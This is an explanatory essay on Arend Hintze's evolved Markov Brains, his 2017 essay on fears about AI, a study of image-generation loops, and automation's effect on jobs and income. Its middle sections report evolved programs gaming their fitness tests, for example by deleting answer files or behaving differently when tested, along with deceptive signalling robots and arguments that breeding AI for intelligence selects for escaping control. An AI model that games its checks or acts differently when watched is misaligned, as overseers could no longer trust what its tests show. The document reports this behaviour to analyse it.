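# Arend Hintze on what to fear from AI, and on machines that might have minds

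## Who Arend Hintze is and how artificial brains are evolved

Arend Hintze is a professor at Dalarna University in Sweden who studies how intelligence evolves, mostly by breeding small artificial brains inside a computer. Readers outside that field are more likely to know him from two essays in The Conversation, an online magazine where academics write for the general public.

The first essay, published in November 2016, sorts AI into four types: reactive machines, machines with limited memory, machines with theory of mind (the ability to represent what other agents know, want or feel) and self-aware machines. The World Economic Forum ran it on 15 November as *The four types of AI*. The robotics site Robohub ran it on 30 November as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings*, and Inverse ran it as *The 4 Types of AI That Will Rule Our Future*. Teaching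 sites such as Coursera still use the scheme. The second essay, Hintze's *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI* (2017), describes four fears: unforeseen failures, misuse, wrong social priorities, and a "nightmare scenario" in which a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human intelligence) no longer needs people. Scientific American reprinted it on 14 July 2017, and CBS News also ran it.

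Both essays draw on Hintze's research, so it is hard to judge either without knowing what his evolved brains are. In the second, he is "not very concerned" about unintended consequences in the kind of AI he builds, because he expects evolution to find and remove errors while the machines are still in simulation. The four types differ partly in what a machine can remember and represent, which his group measures in evolved brains.

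In a blog post from his postdoctoral years at Michigan State University, Hintze traces his work on artificial brains back to childhood, when he tried to program an AI on one of the first home computers. After many more attempts over the years, he decided that no human would ever write such a program. But evolution had produced intelligent beings without any plan, so he took up biology and earned a doctorate in genetics and developmental biology, studying how a nematode egg turns into a tiny worm. He then concluded that living things were too limited for studying evolution and switched to simulations. He built a model of an artificial cell whose metabolism could evolve, which meant working out how to translate a genome into a network. He also worked on evolutionary game theory, with virtual players whose strategies were sets of probabilities. The artificial brains draw on both the translation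 of genomes into networks and the use of probabilities.

By 2010 Hintze was publishing with Christoph Adami, a Michigan State physicist and microbiologist who works on digital evolution, which applies mutation, inheritance and selection to programs or simulated creatures. When the essays came out, Hintze was an assistant professor of integrative biology and computer science at Michigan State and ran a lab that Michigan Public, the local radio network, introduced to listeners in January 2017 as the Hintze Lab. Richter (2019) wrote a bachelor's thesis in that lab, and Hintze later moved to Dalarna as professor of microdata analysis. Dalarna University's *Experts in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists neuroevolution as his main field and also describes his research on how society should regulate AI and how AI will change society.

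### Neuroevolution, step by step

Neuroevolution means producing artificial brains by digital evolution instead of designing them. Hintze uses the word "evolution" strictly, for processes that have inheritance, variation and natural selection. In the blog post, he complains of having read through thirty years of "evolutionary" game theory that mostly lacked them. His 2018 essay, *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences*, gives his plainest illustration. Several AI systems steer virtual cars, those that drive most safely are copied into the next generation with small random changes, and the process repeats.

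A real run is more complicated. In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) evolved brains that detect movement. Hintze was not an author, but he helped develop the type of brain they used.

They began with 100 genomes, each a string of 5,000 random numbers between 0 and 255. The computer translated every genome into a brain and gave each brain the same test. Two light receptors sit side by side, and each is on or off at two successive moments, which makes 16 possible patterns. Three of these count as motion in one direction, three as motion in the other, and ten as no motion. The brain signals which it detects through two output nodes. Both on means the first direction, both off means the second, and only one on means no motion.

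The fitness function, the score that decides which creatures reproduce, gave 10 points for a correct answer on a moving pattern, 3 for a correct answer on a stationary one, and nothing for a wrong answer. These uneven rewards made each of the three classes worth 30 points, so a brain that answered "stationary" to everything got a third of the maximum. If every pattern had counted the same, that useless brain would have scored ten out of sixteen, and a population might well have got stuck there.

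The higher a brain's score, the better its chance of becoming a parent, and the top 5% also had a guaranteed place in the next generation. The program deliberately introduced errors when it copied a genome. Each number had a 0.5% chance of changing, or about 25 changes in a genome of 5,000 numbers, and occasionally the program deleted or duplicated a whole gene. It then tested the new generation.

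Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues evolved 100 separate populations for 10,000 generations each, or about a million brains per population. Although the task was small, the best brain ended up classifying all 16 patterns correctly in only 75 of the populations.

The 75 successful brains also differed from one another. To see how they worked, the researchers removed one component at a time and ran the test again. Some brains needed only two components and others needed ten, with an average just under five. In most brains, the components whose removal changed nothing outnumbered the ones that were needed. So evolution produces a working circuit, but someone still has to take it apart to learn how it works.

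Gradient descent, the method used to train today's language models, calculates which way to nudge each adjustable number in a network to reduce the error. Evolution needs only a score at the end, so it can also work on parts that are simply on or off, which have no gradient. The drawback is that it produces an enormous number of failed brains.

### Inside a Markov Brain

The brains in that experiment were Markov Brains. Jeffrey Edlund wrote the first version, and Hintze later wrote a framework that other experiments built on. The standard description is *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017).

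A Markov Brain is a row of nodes plus a set of logic gates that connect them. In the basic form, each node is either 0 or 1. Sensor nodes take their values from the simulated world, motor nodes control the creature's body, and hidden nodes do neither. The motion detectors had two sensor nodes, twelve hidden nodes and two motor nodes.

In each time step, the world sets the sensor nodes, every gate reads its input nodes, all the gates write their results at once, and the body acts on the values in the motor nodes. The next state therefore depends only on the present one (and on chance, if the gates are random), which is called the Markov property, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. If two gates write to the same node, their outputs add up, and a gate that needs on/off inputs treats any total above zero as "on".

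A gate's table determines its output for each combination of inputs. In a deterministic gate that output is fixed, while in a probabilistic gate it is drawn at random using probabilities listed in the table. With two inputs and two outputs, for example, the input 0,1 might lead to the outputs 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 or 1,1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. A gate with *n* inputs and *m* outputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows and 2ᵐ columns, and each row must sum to 1. A deterministic gate is the special case in which every row has a single 1 and the rest zeros. Hintze and colleagues usually allow up to four inputs and four outputs, and have found that deterministic brains evolve faster on most behavioural tasks.

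The genome encodes all of this. The program reads it from left to right, looking for a start codon (a term from genetics), which is a pair of numbers that marks the beginning of a gate. The pair 42, 213 marks a probabilistic gate, and 43, 212 marks a deterministic one. The 42 refers to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The numbers that follow specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which nodes it reads and writes, and what its table contains, and the rest of the genome has no effect.

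Start codons are rare by design. A given pair of numbers turns up by chance about once in 65,536 positions, so only about one in thirteen random genomes of 5,000 numbers would contain a given start codon. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues planted four in each genome to get evolution going. After that, new gates can come from duplication. In the typical set-up that Hintze and colleagues describe, each time a genome is copied there is a 20% chance that a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers is duplicated. A probabilistic gate takes up about 300 numbers, so one duplication can add a complete spare gate, which later mutations can alter.

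These brains can have memory even though each state depends only on the one before. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) explain in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* that a gate can preserve a node's value by repeatedly writing it to that node or another one.

### A worked example

Take a brain with three nodes, one sensor, one hidden and one motor, and a single deterministic gate. The gate reads the sensor and the hidden node. It writes to the hidden node and the motor node, according to this table:

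| Sensor | Hidden | New hidden | New motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden column is the logical function OR, which gives 1 if either input is 1. The motor column is AND, which gives 1 only if both are. As an example, the other two nodes start at 0 and the sensor picks up a flash of light, then darkness, then another flash.

| Step | Sensor | Hidden before | Hidden after | Motor after |
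|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first flash switches the hidden node on. In the dark step, the sensor supplies nothing, but the gate reads the 1 in the hidden node and writes it back. When the second flash arrives, both inputs are 1, so the creature moves. With a single gate and one bit of memory, this brain responds to the second flash and not the first, no matter how much time passes between them.

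A mutation could change the number that encodes the second row of the table, so that the inputs 0,1 give 0,0 instead of 1,0. The hidden column, which read 0, 1, 1, 1 from top to bottom, would then read 0, 0, 1, 1, so it would copy the sensor instead of computing OR. In the same three steps, the first flash would switch the hidden node on and the dark step would switch it off. The hidden node would be off when the second flash came, so the motor node would stay at 0.

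The mutant still moves if two flashes come in consecutive steps, because the copy survives for one step. If food in the simulated world follows any second flash, the mutant starves and the mutation dies out. If food follows only a quick double flash, and moving at other times wastes energy, the mutant has more offspring than its parent. The fitness function therefore determines whether the same mutation is good or bad.

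Larger brains work the same way with more gates, and some have other kinds of gates. Timer gates fire at fixed intervals. Feedback gates adjust their own probability tables during the creature's life, which lets it learn as well as inherit behavior. For this to work, its ancestors must first have evolved the machinery to distinguish positive feedback from negative.

### MABE, and how small all this is

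In 2017, Clifford Bohm, Nitash C G and Hintze presented the Modular Agent Based Evolver (MABE), a program that helps researchers tell whether a result from a Markov Brain is a fact about evolution or a quirk of Markov Brains. MABE's documentation explains the program using rats in a maze. The rat is the organism, with a brain and a genome that serves as the brain's blueprint. The maze is the world, the "optimizer" stands for the person who decides which rats will breed, and the "archivist" stands for the record keeper. Worlds, optimizers, archivists, brains and genomes are the five kinds of module, and a user can exchange any one for another of its kind. *MABE*, an introduction to the software, gives the most useful case, in which a user replaces the Markov Brain with a conventional neural network, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the result changes. A user can test a new maze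 or breeding rule in the same way.

The brains evolved in MABE are not comparable to anything in commercial use. A brain of 16 on/off nodes has 65,536 possible states. Hintze and colleagues cap the genome at around 20,000 numbers, most of which may do nothing. Large language models store what they have learned in hundreds of billions of numbers, and some use more than a trillion, which is at least ten million times as many. One version of the Markov Brain software allows thousands of nodes, but this narrows the gap only slightly. The brains' tasks are also much simpler. Hintze's early robots found their way through something like a maze, or caught small objects and avoided large ones, and in the 2017 essay Hintze wrote of "baby steps" towards machines that can "remember a couple of bits".

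Hintze expected those steps to lead "soon" to much better general intelligence, and eventually to the human level. Rival methods advanced much further and faster. In the old blog post, he had asked why there were still no self-driving cars or computers that write books. Part of his answer was that a neural network has to be taught from outside to do "one and only one task". Language models are also neural networks taught from outside, but a single model can translate, write software and draft a book. Hintze has observed what evolution does to errors only in brains small enough to analyze gate by gate.

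## Unforeseen failures, and whether evolution prevents them

The first of the four fears in the 2017 essay is that AI will fail in ways nobody foresaw. Hintze's fictional example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His real ones are the Titanic, the space shuttle and Chernobyl. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Complex systems fail through combinations of small faults. Engineers may know every component well and still not know how the components behave together.
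2. AI researchers build systems of this kind. They take a finding from cognitive science, turn it into an algorithm and add it to what they already have, without understanding intelligence first.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people will give it more responsibility, so its failures will do more harm.
4. People make mistakes, so a truly safe AI is probably impossible.

When Hintze wrote this, the famous AI systems played *Jeopardy!* and Go, and the worst an ordinary person could suffer from their errors was a lost bet.

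The first premise is true of many accidents, but ignorance of the parts was not the whole problem with the shuttle Challenger, because engineers warned about its seals the night before launch. The second is out of date in its details, since today's language models come mainly from training one large network on a huge amount of data, not from adding one module after another. But their makers have no theory of intelligence either, and they now connect the models to tools, to company software and to each other. The third premise has come true.

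The conclusion is the weak point. Fallible people also build airliners, and most passengers board them without hesitation. Nothing is "truly safe" if that means free of all risk, but the premises don't rule it out if it means safe enough to use. They do support the more modest claim that testing the parts separately won't reveal how the whole will fail.

### The exemption for evolved AI

Hintze gives two reasons in Scientific American for exempting his own evolved AI from this fear. Each generation gets better at handling the errors of earlier ones, and researchers are more likely to find unintended consequences in simulation, where they can do no harm. He claims only that neuroevolution "might reduce the likelihood" of such consequences. His argument in the essay is the opposite of a view sometimes credited to him, that evolved AI is less predictable and harder to control.

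Evolved brains can't be exempted on the grounds that we understand them better. Robohub's *Arend Hintze*, a profile in the lab's own words, says the lab uses evolution because its members "simply don't want to wait" for neuroscience and cognitive science to explain the mind. So the second premise applies to evolved brains as much as to any others, and their exemption depends on how well the simulation tests them.

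Selection can miss a fault because it rarely shows up. Suppose a brain has a fatal fault that appears in one situation out of 100,000, and each creature meets 1,000 situations in its life. About 99% of the creatures with the fault never meet that situation, so on average the fault reduces their offspring by about 1%. In a population of 100, a disadvantage that small is around the point where luck matters more than selection, and the fault can easily spread. If the same brain is put into a million machines that each meet 1,000 situations a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day.

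Common faults can also survive if they raise the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolved programs that surprised the people running the experiments. Hintze's collaborator Christoph Adami is a co-author, but Hintze is not.

In one of the stories, Robert Feldt evolved software in 1997 to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The simulator could only store numbers up to a certain size, and anything larger rolled over to zero. Software that braked with enormous force therefore registered zero force and got a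 perfect score, though on a real ship it would have been about the worst in the population.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, produced several unforeseen failures. Its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. Given a broken sorting program and a test of whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. With no answers left to compare against, the test gave that program and all the others a perfect score.

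The most worrying story comes from Charles Ofria at Michigan State, who was studying digital organisms that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to do it faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the organisms began to speed up anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the faster mutants passed the test.

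Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

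In all these cases, selection kept whatever scored well. Hintze needs it to remove behavior that people don't want, but it only removes behavior that lowers the score. Ofria's filter even made things worse in one respect, because it gave an advantage to organisms that behaved differently when tested.

Hintze's best defence is that all of this happened in simulation, which is where he wants faults to turn up. No aircraft crashed, Feldt found the flaw in the simulator, and Ofria found a filter that worked. Lehman and colleagues call such cases "unintended debugging", and Feldt's experiment helped to start a field of research that uses search methods such as evolution to find software faults.

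That is a good reply, but it only supports his second reason. People, not evolution, removed these faults after noticing them. Feldt was suspicious because the results were too good, and Ofria noticed because he was still measuring the organisms outside the test. A less spectacular exploit might go unnoticed, and a collection of anecdotes can only include the exploits that somebody caught. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch what their simulated creatures do instead of trusting the score, and to look for loopholes the way an adversary would.

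A machine can also pass every test as intended and then fail under conditions the tests didn't cover. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two electrical signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's lab, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

### Who controls reproduction

Other researchers do hold the view sometimes attributed to Hintze. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* carries the abstract of a paper in which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as they do in Hintze's lab, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

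Breeding has made farm animals easier to control, but according to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three think that selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control. They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria's organisms are a small example. The worry also applies to Hintze's program, since its ultimate aim is human-level intelligence.

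The philosopher Maarten Boudry is less alarmed. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Friederich reject the argument that evolution will inevitably give AI the drives for dominance and self-preservation that animals have. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters how far it is directed from the top down. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but considers the claims about how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has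 become evolvable enough to need controls.

Hintze's existing brains are very safe in this respect. A Markov Brain with a few dozen nodes relies on a program to copy it, and the researcher can stop that program. It is much less clear that a breeder could keep that much control over something as intelligent as a person, which is the case where the exemption would matter.

### Breeding machines to be kind

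Hintze also reasons that human altruism and trustworthiness are probably products of evolution, so researchers could set up virtual worlds where evolution favors machines that "demonstrate kindness, honesty and empathy". This might produce trustworthy companions and "fewer ruthless killer robots".

To do this, the program needs something to score, such as how much food a creature gives away or how often its signals are true. For empathy, it might reward a creature for helping another whose need it has to infer. But these all measure behavior, so a creature that cares about others gets the same score as one that helps only when its help is scored. Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

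Competition makes honesty harder still. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small robots with blue lights earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. In some cases, robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up at the poison. In other runs, robots lit up when they found food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them. The experiments didn't reward honesty, so they don't refute Hintze's proposal, but they suggest that a reward for honesty would have to exceed what a creature gains by deceiving its rivals.

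The best argument for the proposal is that something like it has already worked. Natural selection depended only on surviving offspring, not on anyone's motives, and yet people really love their children and friends. Perhaps caring about others is the easiest way to make a creature helpful in many kinds of situations. But the same process produced the hatred and war that Hintze complains of later in the essay. And caring is the easiest way only if pretending to care is hard, which may not be true for a machine intelligent enough to recognize a test. Hintze also hopes for "more obedient servants", but an obedient machine will do cruel things for a cruel owner, which leads to his separate fear of misuse.

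It is possible to evolve something closer to a motive. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, worked with groups of five AI players that collect apples. In one of their two games, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and the cleaning itself earns nothing. A player that learns only from its own apples has every reason to leave the cleaning to others. So the researchers gave each player a second source of reward:

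total reward = reward from the game + *u*(how all the players are doing)

Here *u* is a tiny neural network that turns how the whole group is doing into an inner reward or penalty. The players learn how to act during their lives, while *u* changes only by evolution. In the most interesting version, all five players in a game share the same *u*, and its fitness is the group's total score. Wang and colleagues report that this overcame the conflict between individual and group without anyone designing the inner reward by hand. These players do more than act generously for points, because they learn from how others are doing. But *u* still spreads only because it raises the group's score, and any other inner reward that raised the score as much would have spread equally well.

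Hintze's own group has tried a simpler approach. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) put four creatures with Markov Brains in the corners of a room of 16 by 16 tiles, full of food. For 100 time steps, the creatures could move, eat, beep to each other and hand over food. All four then got the same score, which was either the average, the largest or the smallest of the amounts they had collected.

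To see why this matters, suppose the four creatures collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 pieces. The average is 25, the maximum 40 and the minimum 10. If the first creature gives 10 pieces to the last, they have 30, 30, 20 and 20. The average is still 25 and the maximum falls to 30, but the minimum doubles to 20, so the gift is rewarded only if the group is scored by its minimum.

The researchers evolved populations of 100 creatures for 50,000 generations and repeated each experiment 40 times. Some groups had four creatures picked at random, and others had four clones. Clones scored by the average or the minimum collected the most food, with no significant difference between the two. Scoring by the minimum led to a nearly equal division of the food, while the average left more inequality and the maximum concentrated the food in one creature. The minimum also gave the most equal division when the researchers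 replaced evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards during its life. It also did well in a second task, where the agents had to cross an intersection.

So a scoring rule can produce fair behavior without reducing efficiency, at least in a small room. It is less clear that the creatures have become considerate. The equal division was clearest among clones, and a creature that feeds its clone helps its own genome. Schossau and colleagues also claim an advantage over "purely selfish strategies", but none of the three rules in the foraging task rewards a creature for what it collects itself. They leave open whether the rule would work in a group that includes selfish agents or people.

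### Two models in a loop

In December 2025, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau published *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, which reports an experiment on a system that was not produced by evolution. They connected two AI models built by other people: Stable Diffusion XL, which makes a picture from a text, and LLaVA, which describes a picture in words. They gave Stable Diffusion XL a text, passed its picture to LLaVA, used the description as the next text, and repeated the loop 100 times.

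They wanted the starting texts to be as varied as possible. A language model wrote scenes of up to 30 words, and a search program replaced the least unusual ones with more unusual ones over the course of 2,000 rounds, ending with a set of 100. The researchers ran each scene at seven "temperatures", settings that control how random the describer's word choice is, for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, under pressure to sell a fragile peace deal while military action loomed. Later pictures showed people reading in a library. The library became grander, and the run ended with an empty, luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city lights at night or pastoral villages. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

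To measure the drift, they turned each description into a list of 384 numbers and calculated the cosine distance between lists, 1 − **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖‖**v**‖), which is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction and 1 for two that are unrelated. The final descriptions were at a distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from the originals. After about 20 rounds, the change from one step to the next levelled off at about 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. Higher temperatures, which add randomness, made the runs fluctuate more, but they ended up among much the same motifs.

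The count of 12 motifs is approximate. The method behind it sorts the final descriptions into groups and stops when adding more groups no longer helps much. It gave between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analyzed each temperature separately, and some of the 12 are broad, such as "sports and action imagery". The pictures are better evidence that the starting texts no longer matter, because so many of them show lighthouses and grand rooms.

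Hintze and colleagues also tested all 16 pairings of four image generators with four describers, running each pair 40 times. The pictures again drifted to generic motifs, though the motifs varied somewhat from pair to pair. The choice of describer accounted for about 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. A separate study, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), also found that such loops settle quickly, with successive pictures generally very similar from the second round on.

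Hintze and colleagues extended some runs to 1,000 rounds but did not analyze these systematically. The motif from around round 100 mostly stayed. Gizmodo's *AI Image Generators Default to the Same 12 Photo Styles, Study Finds* reports that later variations still tended to come from the popular motifs, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) mentions rare jumps from one motif to another after several hundred rounds. It also quotes Hintze on where the runs might end up: "Does everybody end up in Paris or something? We don't know."

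The researchers were surprised because the task looks easy. If one model describes a house on a hillside and another draws it, the result should still be a house on a hillside. Some loss was likely, though, because a picture can't show that a peace deal is fragile, and a description of at most 50 words leaves out most of the picture, so the next model has to fill the gaps. It is more surprising that so many different losses led to the same few kinds of image.

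Hintze argues that the models fill the gaps with what was common in their training images, which may include too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Elsewhere in the paper, he and his colleagues give a different explanation, "fundamental architectural constraints". They suggest training models on different collections of images to see whether the motifs change.

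The loop resembles the first premise of the 2017 essay, in that each model does its job well enough, but together they do something that neither was built to do. This comparison is the reference's, not Hintze's, and it is limited because an unwanted lighthouse is not a disaster. The loop also shows a benefit of simulation, since the researchers found the fault by running the whole system many times, and tests of the separate models might never have revealed it.

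Hintze and colleagues conclude that creative diversity needs either "sustained human-AI interplay" or systems designed to resist convergence. Their evidence for human involvement is indirect, because no person took part in any of the loops and they rely instead on research about people. Stories retold from memory also drift towards what the tellers expect, while people who communicate through drawings keep more variety if they can respond to each other.

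People disagree about whether any of this amounts to cultural stagnation. Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, thinks it does. In *'Visual elevator music'* (2026), he argues that culture now passes constantly through systems that summarize, rank and regenerate it, and that the loop shows what such systems preserve when nobody intervenes. Critics had mostly worried about future models training on the output of earlier ones. Here the variety disappeared without any retraining, and Elgammal concludes that stagnation is "already happening".

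He also mentions the obvious objections: hardly anyone uses image generators this way, people also lose details when they describe pictures, and painting survived photography. The first is the most serious, because the experiment measured what two models do when left alone, while culture depends on what people ask for, select and throw away. Hintze and colleagues are more careful, and write only that widespread use of such systems "could" make visual culture more uniform.

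There is also some evidence that AI loops needn't end in generic images. On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, and one user who started from an alien face unexpectedly arrived at a car. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models replaced the human breeders. The models reproduced Picbreeder's open-ended process and produced pictures distinct from those people had bred.

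## Misuse, work, wealth and superintelligence

In the essay that Scientific American reprinted, Hintze concedes that even a machine without faults can do harm if its owner wants it to, and that neuroevolution "doesn't prevent misuse". His passage on misuse is short and describes no actual case. He calls misuse "a moral question, not a scientific one" and says his duty as a scientist is to report what his experiments show, whether he likes the results or not.

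Part of this is clearly right. If selfish creatures did better than generous ones in one of his simulations, Hintze would have to publish that, and a lab that hid unwelcome results would be no use to anyone, including people who want to prevent misuse. But this duty covers existing results and doesn't settle which experiments to run, what to build or what to release. A chemist who finds that a compound is poisonous must not call it safe, but honesty doesn't require looking for stronger poisons or publishing the recipe.

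The essay opens with Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, whose history shows how little the division settles. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to hold back their measurements of the neutrons released when uranium splits, because he feared Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Nobody doubted the measurements, but the physicists disagreed about whether to publish them, which was a moral question that only scientists were in a position to answer.

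Hintze's own work also involves such choices. He can only report whether a population evolves memory, but he hopes to create human-level intelligence, and there can be moral reasons for or against creating it.

He seems to see the problem, because the next part of the essay begins, "Being a scientist doesn't absolve me of my humanity, though." As a "moral and political being", he must consider what his work may do to society. So he does not mean that a scientist can ignore consequences in the lab. But Hintze never says that the moral person may overrule the scientist, and he mentions no result he would withhold or project he would drop. When he comes to inequality, he writes that his research "will not change that" and leaves the matter to his "political self". He accepts responsibility for the effects of his work, but treats it as separate from the research itself. His plan to breed kind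 machines fits badly with this separation, because a moral aim decides what that experiment selects for.

In 2017 the division caused him very little trouble, because nobody could do much damage with a brain that remembers a couple of bits. The division would matter far more if the program succeeded.

### Who gains when machines do the work

Hintze's third fear is that society will build advanced AI without having decided what it wants from it. He thinks this is partly because nobody knows yet what AI will be able to do. But he expects machines to take over mental as well as physical work, and his examples include taxi drivers, pilots, emergency doctors, surgeons, lawyers and investment advisers. He thinks machines may one day do every job, including his own. In our current society, he writes, automation pushes people out of work, "making the people who own the machines richer and everyone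 else poorer".

That last claim is too strong as history. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that American workers' share of national income stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001. In those decades, tractors, shipping containers and factory robots replaced a lot of labor. But national income was growing, so a steady share meant growing pay, and people who lost their jobs to machines could usually find work that machines couldn't do.

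This doesn't refute Hintze's argument, because he is thinking of a future with no such work left. Nearly everything would then depend on who owns the machines. If everyone owned an equal share, full automation would be more like a long holiday, but if a few people owned them all, everyone else would live on charity or taxes. He is therefore right to call this a political problem, though he doesn't propose a solution.

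Hintze's prediction about his own job has held up well. He imagined "a large number of machines tirelessly researching how to make even smarter machines", and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now speed up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

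These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research, and the mix of tasks changed over those months. Suppose that agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the success rate is 46%, although the agents are no better than before. The agents probably did improve, but the figures can't separate that improvement from the change in tasks.

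The agents' performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. OpenAI's figures show machines doing a growing part of AI research, but they are weak evidence of whether researchers will lose their jobs.

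The most relevant finding on jobs in general comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

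A gap between the trend and the actual number of jobs doesn't show what caused it. The report's own researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that the decline started long before advances in AI threatened more widespread losses. In June, Axios (2026) described two papers that attribute the troubles of young office workers to remote work. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues that we should compare the current number of jobs with the number there would be if generative AI had never arrived. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe that second number, and a pre-pandemic trend is a poor substitute for it.

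The report's figures on job advertisements are better evidence that AI is taking over routine junior tasks. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, since the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired too many people in 2021.

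Hintze cared at least as much about wealth as about jobs, and the figures on income look worse. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive less than half of US income in 2026, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure that gives a higher share, but that share also fell, from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

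The owners' share has grown, as Hintze feared. But AI can't have started the decline in the workers' share, which began in 2001, when no company could buy anything like today's systems. AI may have sped up the recent decline, though the totals don't show how. Higher profits at companies that sell AI chips, for example, could lower the workers' share without AI replacing anyone.

A smaller share also does not mean that workers are poorer. If total income grows by a fraction *g* while the workers' share falls from *s*₀ to *s*₁, their income is multiplied by (1 + *g*) × *s*₁/*s*₀. With the Bureau's two figures, workers break even if total income grows by 21%. The American economy has grown by far more than that since 2000, even per person, so workers have gained on average, but by much less than the owners.

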